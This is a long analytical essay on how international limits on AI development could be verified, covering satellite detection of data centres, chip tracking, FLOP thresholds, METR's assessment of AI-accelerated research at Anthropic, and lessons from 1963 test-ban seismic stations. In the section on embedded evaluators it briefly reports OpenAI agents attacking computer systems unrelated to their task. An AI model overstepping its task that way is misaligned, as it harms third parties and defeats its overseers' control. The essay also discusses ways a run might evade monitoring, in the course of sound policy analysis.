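Insiders are the most valuable of the four because they may know what the chips were doing. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite an American financial regulator that pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their reports lead to. It paid three people a total of $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But that scheme works because the government that rewards the informants can also protect them and punish the firm. An engineer at a secret state laboratory would be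 informing on their own government to a foreign power. Wasil and colleagues accept that rewards may not be enough if a state physically stops employees from making contact, and suggest regular interviews, which would need that state's consent.

Customs records can show an unexplained surge in imported chips. But they are already becoming somewhat less useful in the most important case, because Horinger runs on Huawei's chips rather than imported ones.

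### What the chips are doing

Outside observers can often tell that a building is an AI data centre, although specialists disagree about how often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Horinger suggests this is too pessimistic for modern sites. An ordinary server rack commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of Blackwell chips uses about ten times as much, so the amount of cooling around a building reveals a good deal about its contents.

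The method can miss or misjudge some data centres. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as chips get hotter. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts with a cooling system that has no central chillers. The campus must still release its heat somewhere, but analysts used to counting chillers could misjudge it.

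Training and inference are much harder to tell apart, because they can use the same chips, cooling and power lines. Outsiders may not even know who is using a site, since AI companies rent much of their computing from others and often keep the arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips, but says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The evidence that the site is used for training is the operator's own description.

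Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details down to 3.5 metres. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run constantly. That would distinguish it from an empty building or a factory that closes at night, but would not distinguish training from inference if users in many time zones kept the site busy around the clock.

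A continuous record of electricity use would be more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so power use should stay high day and night and drop suddenly when something breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Teague and colleagues report, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. When a data centre serves the public instead, its power use tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work or smooth the load with batteries. Training by trial and error also consists largely of inference, so its power use may fit neither pattern. Recording dips that last minutes would also require access to a meter, because a satellite passes overhead only now and then.

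Even a perfect electricity meter would not show exactly how much computing a site did or what it was for. Suppose a site's computers used 40 megawatts for 100 days, or 96 gigawatt-hours. That is enough for 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s and 16-bit numbers, and for nearly four times as much with Blackwell chips and 8-bit numbers. The operator could have used it for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, for ten runs of 10²⁵, or for answering questions from the public. Electricity use limits the total amount of computing but does not show how the operator divided it, which determines whether any single run broke a ban on runs above some size.

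### Missile silos and data centres

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." The company favours having the option to pause frontier AI development, but doubts that developers could easily detect a rival who carried on, let alone verify that everyone had stopped. It adds that the inputs to training have many other uses and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks the company still understates the obstacles, since it never mentions China.

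In its overview of AI data centres, Epoch AI emphasises that they are hard to conceal. A gigawatt-scale site takes thousands of construction workers from many organisations, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch AI therefore rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The two claims are compatible, because Anthropic is writing about the training run and Epoch AI about the building. SALT I, which limited silos but not the warheads on each missile, is a close parallel. A large data centre is about as visible as a field of silos, but a training run inside it is as well hidden as the warheads were.

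How far each claim holds depends on the size of the training run. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Nobody could build a new site for that many without attracting attention. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Anthropic's comparison applies to the building as well, because a few megawatts of computers can fit into an ordinary industrial site. Between these sizes, much depends on how hard the owner tries to hide the site. Epoch AI's record is weak evidence of how well hiding would work, because most of the sites in its database belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or at least did not try to disguise them. Anthropic gives no figures to support its comparison.

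Hiding a large data centre well would be expensive. Teague and colleagues examined an unusual option, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Thermal satellites would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water. But a training run of that size needs constant repairs by hand, which are very difficult in sealed underwater capsules. Construction would also be conspicuous. Fewer than 20 countries can build full-sized submarines, the nearest thing to the pressure vessels required, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

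A government that already has large data centres may not need a secret one to hide a training run. On Epoch AI's central estimate, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. The operator would only need to move some of the chips from other work, and nothing visible from above would have to change.

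## Which AI restrictions could be checked without inspectors

A foreign government can photograph a data centre but cannot see what its chips are computing. It could therefore check a limit on large new buildings mostly by satellite, but even evaluators with access to internal records would struggle to judge whether companies were complying with a limit on how fast they improve their models.

A limit also has to restrain something its supporters fear, and they fear different things. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and lists worries including data centres' electricity use, lost jobs and cyberattacks. A ban on new data centres would directly hold down electricity use, but it would do little to prevent cyberattacks by existing models.

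### Two questions about dual-use technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, describe technologies with both military and civilian uses by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and integration is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry rely on the technology.

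If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more monitoring, and often inspectors. If the technology is widespread, inspectors checking one use will learn secrets about many others. Missiles in silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so they suit arms control well. Civilian and military nuclear work are harder to tell apart, but the industry is narrow enough for states to tolerate inspectors. Ships are common, but a battleship looks so unlike a cargo vessel that states could limit warships without much access to shipyards. Drones and cyber weapons are widespread and hard to tell from civilian technology, and Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on such technologies.

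Daley thinks large AI clusters fall awkwardly between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is an industrial site that is easy to spot, but the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

The first question about an AI limit is therefore whether outsiders can tell the banned activity from permitted ones. If they can, they do not need inspectors, and integration matters mainly because it raises the limit's economic cost. If they cannot, integration largely determines whether a government could accept inspectors.

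### New data centres and named sites

An agreement could ban new data centres with more than 100 megawatts of IT power. Such a site would be hard to hide, and analysts could estimate its power from the cooling equipment. If 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, as Epoch AI expects, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate for a site exactly at the limit would exceed 167 megawatts about once in 40 times. A government that complained only about estimates above that figure would rarely make a false accusation. It would miss a 200-megawatt site about one time in four but would almost always catch a 300-megawatt site.

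False alarms could also come from misidentified cooling equipment, or from a cloud data centre that has little to do with AI. The parties could avoid arguments about which data centres count by applying the limit to all of them. That would make the limit easier to check but would also stop a lot of harmless construction.

Owners could still replace old chips with better ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest site has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, while computing per megawatt at such sites has grown about 1.4-fold. A freeze on power would therefore considerably slow the growth in the largest sites' computing capacity, but not stop it. Companies could also build several sites just under the limit and link them.

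An agreement could instead name particular data centres and require their owners to shut them down, so outsiders would know where to look. They would probably notice vapour, moving fans or heat if a whole building restarted, but perhaps not if the owner ran only a few racks. Maintenance work could cause a false alarm, which a question through the AI incident channel might settle.

The chips in a closed data centre are much easier to move than the building, so the owner might have to display them or destroy them in view of the other side. Otherwise, they could be used again elsewhere. The Americans could count the missiles leaving Cuba in 1962 because Soviet crews similarly uncovered them. If the chips stayed in the building, the owner could restart it quickly if the agreement broke down.

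Closing data centres would immediately reduce the computing available for training and inference. But owners would keep their finished models, and losing a few sites might barely affect a country with many others.

### Chip production and exports

Advanced AI chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so they are an obvious thing to limit. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said access to these chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States.

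A limit on chip exports hardly needs foreign inspectors at the point of sale, because the exporting government can examine its own companies' sales and customs forms. Tracking the chips after the first sale is much harder. The 1963 treaty created mutual restrictions, whereas one country imposes an export limit on another. The limit works without the other country's consent, but gives that country no reason to cooperate.

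A mutual limit on AI chip production would be harder to monitor. Chip factories are few and large enough for outsiders to see, but the same factory may make processors for both phones and AI, and it is hard to tell from outside which it is making. Inspectors could tell the products apart, but they would also see manufacturing processes that are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

Gaps in today's records suggest how large a violation outsiders might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten could not trace 4.5 million chips to a specific company. If each of those chips were as powerful as one H100, 7 per cent of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Intelligence agencies could no doubt trace more, but resales, chips in storage and small buyers would still cause false alarms.

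A limit on chips addresses more of the common fears about AI than a limit on training, because inference also requires chips. Its effect is gradual because the chips already sold keep working.

### Very large training runs

If a government bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, outsiders can look for buildings large enough to house one, and a new building of that size would be hard to hide. Existing sites with other lawful uses are harder to check.

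This makes the ban easier to check in some countries than in others. Huawei's site at Horinger is probably too small to complete such a run within three months, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee could finish one in a month. The ban would apply equally to the United States and China, but China would have to rely more on trust, at least until it built larger sites.

How large a violation could go unnoticed at a new secret site depends on the smallest site outsiders could find. If that is 10 megawatts, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, an undetected site could power about 6,400 H100s, including their servers and cooling, and complete about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. With newer chips and 8-bit numbers, it could complete about 7 × 10²⁵. At a known site with enough chips, outsiders might not notice a violation of any size. False alarms would be common because a data centre that serves users around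 the world may run at a constant load, as a training run does.

Even after a model is published, outsiders who use it every day may not know how large its training run was. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that only some of the notable models in their chart have confident estimates of training computation, because public data is lacking.

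Daley considers a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Each side would have warning of the other's progress, but the agreement would not stop that progress. It would still need tamper-evident records from inside the data centres, because outsiders could not tell an undeclared run from other work. Daley also thinks a government that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to warn the other side.

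### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. In November 2025 they proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. It sets two thresholds for training runs:

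| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious threshold because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models.

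A 100-day run at the upper threshold needs only half a megawatt, a twentieth of the power of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. Outside monitoring could not enforce such a ban, and Scher and colleagues do not rely on it. They want the member states to find existing chips, track new ones and monitor both. The search would rely on intelligence agencies, compulsory reporting, informants and inspections of suspect sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Monitoring devices built into the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work.

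The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Woolf describes this kind of rule for military forces. Any larger group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever it was computing. Sixteen H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed would take three weeks to reach the lower threshold and nearly six years to reach the upper one. But they would draw only about 25 kilowatts, so a government would need records or informants to find a group of 17 or 20, and a forgotten rack in a university could easily cause a false alarm.

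The proposal also restricts research that could make AI more capable or help people evade the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect informants and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

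Unlike the 1963 treaty, the proposal starts with limits meant to prevent the danger and then adds whatever monitoring they require. It addresses that danger more fully than any of the other restrictions, but the monitoring would also expose a great deal. Training at this scale is hard to tell from ordinary research, and the chips serve every part of the AI industry. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that combine these two features.

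Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could leak sensitive information and give governments powers they might abuse, but argue that superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of a few people. They also concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### Why limits on training weaken over time

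A FLOP threshold limits the size of a calculation, but its supporters usually care about what the resulting model can do. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, as developers have found better algorithms and data. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

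Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but smaller runs are harder to detect. The table starts from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how much computation and facility power the same capability would need later. It assumes that runs last 100 days and that computing per megawatt doubles every two years.

| Years from now | FLOP, if needs fall 3-fold a year | Site needed | FLOP, if needs fall 1.9-fold a year | Site needed |
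|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 52 MW | 10²⁶ | 52 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 12 MW | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 20 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 MW | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 MW | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 MW |

The site drops below 10 megawatts after about 14 months at the faster rate and about 20 months at the slower rate. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP remains as easy to check but permits increasingly capable models.

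The slower rate comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, while better models had cut it 3.7-fold. If those savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

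One reply to this objection is that some improvements mainly help large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, developers would miss the larger savings from such methods, so a threshold would last longer than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their progress over periods too short for their runs to grow much.

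#### The recent jump in pretraining

Progress may also now be faster than these averages. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

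Whether a limit on training computation would have prevented the jump depends on what caused it. If the cause was better algorithms, a limit would have done little. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved its problems and used the research and computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, a limit on the size of runs would have prevented at least part of the jump. OpenAI has not published enough data for outsiders to decide between the explanations.

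#### Inference and training spread over many sites

Models can also improve after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that limiting pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Letting a finished model work longer on each question can also improve its answers without new training.

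A treaty could address part of this objection by counting reinforcement learning towards the size of a training run. The rest of the objection is an argument for limiting chips or data centres instead of training runs, because extra inference needs them too. Daley defends a training threshold as a useful warning sign for the near future, provided governments expect to replace it.

Developers might also divide a run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, since monitors would have to work out which computations belonged together. The usual reply is that dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and that linking distant sites adds expense and involves more people who might reveal the run. This reply is convincing for runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips, but much weaker at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, where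 21 groups of 16 H100s could together supply enough computing.

### Public releases and inference

A ban on publishing powerful models' weights, the numbers that training produces, would be the easiest restriction to monitor. Publication only matters if people can find and download the weights, so a foreign government could download them too. Outsiders would notice even a single release, however small the model. They might still argue about whether a company or a thief had published the weights, or whether the model was new or a modified version of an old one.

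Governments could also limit public access to models that stay on their owners' computers. Foreign officials could open an account and test the service, although a company might offer different versions to different customers. Checking either restriction would not require a visit to a data centre.

Neither restriction would limit the companies' private work, much as the 1963 treaty did not limit underground testing. A ban on publishing weights could help against criminals who want to remove a model's safeguards and run it themselves. It would not stop a government from using a powerful model in secret, or a model from escaping its developer's control before release. Copies of published weights also spread within hours, so even perfect monitoring would detect a violation too late to reverse it.

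Limits on inference could restrain the use of a dangerous model but are very hard to monitor. Outsiders could check whether a public service had shut down, but not whether the same chips were running the model for the company's own staff. Everyday commercial use would produce constant false alarms, and inspectors would see customers' business as well as the companies' secrets.

A rough calculation shows how much AI work could go unnoticed. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a 10-megawatt site with about 6,400 H100s ran a trillion-parameter model at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, it could process about 320,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,400 copies working at once at 50 tokens a second each.

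Scher and colleagues therefore want to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. They say that once a model can do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring than they propose.

### Automated research and the pace of progress

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The employees worry that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can make them safe. The institute recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying measures to pace this research.

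METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is to measure. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

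METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. If an agreement had limited progress to 1.5 times the earlier rate, even METR could not have been sure whether Anthropic had complied.

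*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. A foreign government could therefore have counted Anthropic's chips perfectly and still missed the acceleration.

Anthropic's public statements gave outsiders incomplete information. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's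 July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can still learn something from public test scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in these scores. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, after it introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may have gone through the same change later, which would make automated research a less likely cause. Public scores can therefore show that released models are improving faster, but not why, and they don't cover models a company keeps to itself.

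Company statistics can also provide some evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to argue that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also depends on a figure that a company under a speed limit would have good reason to withhold.

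The parties to a speed limit would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, with each company waiting at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Loss and capability measures can also diverge. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own private code, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

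### How the restrictions compare

The table assumes that monitors use satellites, public records and trade data but have no inside informants. The third column gives rough judgments for a well-resourced government.

| Restriction | Evidence that reaches outsiders | Smallest violation they would probably notice | Likely false alarms | Distinguishable from permitted activity? | Integrated into ordinary industry? | What it leaves unrestrained |
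|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres above 100 MW | Construction, cooling, power supply | A site two to three times over the limit | Ordinary cloud sites | Mostly | Widely | Better chips, existing sites |
| Closing named sites | Heat, vapour, moving fans | One large building restarting | Maintenance | Yes | Varies by site | Chips moved elsewhere |
| Chip production and exports | Factories, customs and sales records | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips | Resales and stored stock | Exports partly, production barely | Widely | Chips already in use |
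| Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Sites large enough for the run | A new site built for it, but no run at an existing large site | Steady inference | No, at large sites | Widely | Smaller runs, better algorithms |
| Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost nothing | None reliably | Ordinary research | No | Widely | Use of existing models |
| Public release of models or weights | The release itself | One release | Stolen or modified models | Yes | Widely | Secret development and use |
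| Inference | Public services, heat, electricity | A public service still running | Permitted commercial use | No | Very widely | New training |
| Automated research or pace of gains | Test scores of released models, company statements | A large, lasting speed-up in released models | Catching up with a rival's methods | No | Widely within AI companies | Dangerous uses of existing models |

Outsiders could best check restrictions on large buildings and public releases. These would slow the growth of computing or limit access to powerful models, but they would not stop a company from using the computing it already has to automate its research. They would therefore do less to address fears of runaway progress from automated research than concerns about electricity use or criminals using open models.

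### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to check the pace of AI from inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. A limit on buildings would not directly address either problem.

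Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of its employees. They check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
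- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as the difficulty of verification allows.

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifiability and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they had begun work by November. It also proposes laws with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

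In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, starting by finding the chips. Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. But both plans put people on site, because satellites can't detect small training runs or automated research.

Embedded evaluators could learn things that no outside instrument would reveal, but METR's experience also shows how much they depend on the companies they evaluate. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other work. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had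 to take them largely on trust.

American regulators might accept that arrangement, especially if a law gave the evaluators firmer rights. The Chinese government would have much less reason to believe an American organisation that an American company had let in, and Washington would be unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by a Chinese company. Evaluators could reassure a rival government only if that government trusted them and the company let them see its most valuable research. Anthropic's redactions show the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the best evidence of the pace of its research was also the most useful to competitors.

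## Sealed instruments in place of inspectors, then and now

A government that refuses foreign inspectors may still accept their instruments. In the test ban talks, the two sides discussed placing sealed, unattended seismometers on each other's territory. Engineers are now designing devices for data centres that could record how operators use their chips without revealing the models or data on them.

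On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections but, Harriman reported, still accepted unmanned seismic stations, which negotiators called "black boxes". He wanted them as part of a ban on all tests. The boxes would have allowed more checking than observation from outside the country, while revealing less about it than visits to suspicious sites.

### The unmanned stations

The idea of sealed instruments came from a September 1962 conference in London held by Pugwash, a movement of scientists from East and West. In Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, Prime Minister Macmillan credits three American and three Soviet scientists. Khrushchev took up the idea that December and believed Washington had agreed to it. Kennedy (1963) corrected him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. The American scientists had spoken only for themselves, and none of them was a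 seismologist.

An American paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* describes what a station might contain. It would have one set of seismometers for fast vibrations and another for slow ones, each measuring movement in three directions, as well as a clock, calibration equipment, and a recorder that could store two or three months of data. Foreign couriers would still have had to visit every couple of months to collect the records, but they would have gone to the same few places each time.

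The host country might tamper with a box, so the plan included several checks. The recording equipment would be sealed, and international staff or the other side would supervise the equipment and the collection of data, according to the FAS newsletter of March 1963. Kennedy also wanted visiting observers to bring portable seismometers and set them on the station's pedestals. If the two instruments recorded the same tremor differently, something would be wrong with one of them.

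A few sealed boxes could also make a much larger national network believable, by exposing false data from the host's ordinary stations. The Soviet Union had 73 permanent seismic stations and offered to send data from some or all of them to an international centre. The American paper suggested putting most of the boxes in the United States next to existing manned stations, to validate their records. If a box recorded a tremor that was missing from the neighbouring station's record, the other side would know that the host's data were unreliable.

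The two governments disagreed about how many boxes they needed. Moscow offered three in each country. The American paper assumed ten for the United States, three of them in Alaska. William Foster of the US disarmament agency said three in the Soviet Union would not be enough. By April the Americans were asking for seven.

The Soviet delegation also proposed sites for three boxes in the United States: around Augusta and Columbia in South Carolina, around Santa Fe and Albuquerque in New Mexico, and in eastern Washington. Its delegate, Tsarapkin, said Soviet scientists had taken US earthquake zones into account. All three areas were also in or near places where the United States made or designed nuclear weapons, so American officials might have wondered what else the couriers would see.

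#### Why they did not rescue a total ban

Kennedy objected mainly to the locations. Khrushchev's three sites were outside the most active earthquake zones. Kennedy wrote that boxes there would help detect tremors but would do less to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted several near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, and suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three sites.

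That concession did not end the larger disagreement over whether boxes could replace inspectors. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament in December that well-placed stations could help identify some tremors but not all, so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). The Americans agreed. Foster told the Soviet delegation that more data would mean fewer unidentified tremors and so fewer inspections. When the delegation asked for figures, he doubted that an exact relationship existed and said that the number also depended on political judgment.

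By keeping the number of boxes low, Moscow would also have exposed more of its territory to each inspection, because seismologists could not locate a tremor as precisely with fewer stations nearby. In 1961 the Americans had proposed inspection areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming that 19 internationally staffed stations would operate in the Soviet Union. With only automatic boxes and existing stations, they now thought inspectors would need to search 700 to 800 square kilometres.

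The boxes would probably have been more useful than either side realised. The American design included slow-vibration seismometers, which record surface waves, and these waves later proved a good way to tell explosions from earthquakes. But when Khrushchev offered a total ban with boxes and no inspectors in July 1963, nobody had built a joint network to test the idea, so the Americans had no test evidence that boxes would be enough.

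### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists eventually carried out joint trials. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from East and West worked out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data. The group held worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley notes that it spent two decades on concepts later used in the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

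The treaty's International Monitoring System uses seismic, underwater-sound, air-pressure and radioactivity stations around the world. Host countries usually run the stations, which send data to a centre in Vienna. The data carry digital signatures, which are codes calculated from the data with a secret key. These reveal any later alteration and do part of the job that seals and couriers would have done in 1963. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026), Australia hosts 21 of the system's facilities.

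Even with these instruments, the treaty's negotiators kept on-site inspection for events that remained suspicious. This settled the old argument in favour of the American view that instruments supplement inspectors.

The preparation probably helped the negotiators, who agreed on a total ban in about two and a half years after earlier governments had failed for decades. But when they began in 1994, the Cold War was over and most nuclear powers had stopped testing. Good instruments also did not remove the political obstacles. India blocked consensus on the text in 1996, and Australia had to take it to the UN General Assembly. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The stations operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but there is no right to inspect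 until the treaty is in force.

### Instruments for data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, divides the matching problem for AI into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing exists. A device in a known data centre can help with the first task, and can show whether the operator has accounted for all of that site's chips, but it cannot find a secret site elsewhere.

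Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. A complete version of any one layer could be enough by itself, and using several would protect against one failing.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | A rival may not trust the chips' maker |
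| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and monitors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it | Monitors need trusted computers to re-run samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
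| Interviews | Monitors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first three rely on instruments and the last three on people. National intelligence is the only one a government could use without the other side's agreement.

#### Accounting for chip time

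Sensors and taps would often check the operator's own records, as the boxes would have checked the Soviet Union's manned stations. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. An operator records everything its chips have done, monitors confirm enough of the entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip time is not enough for a forbidden training run.

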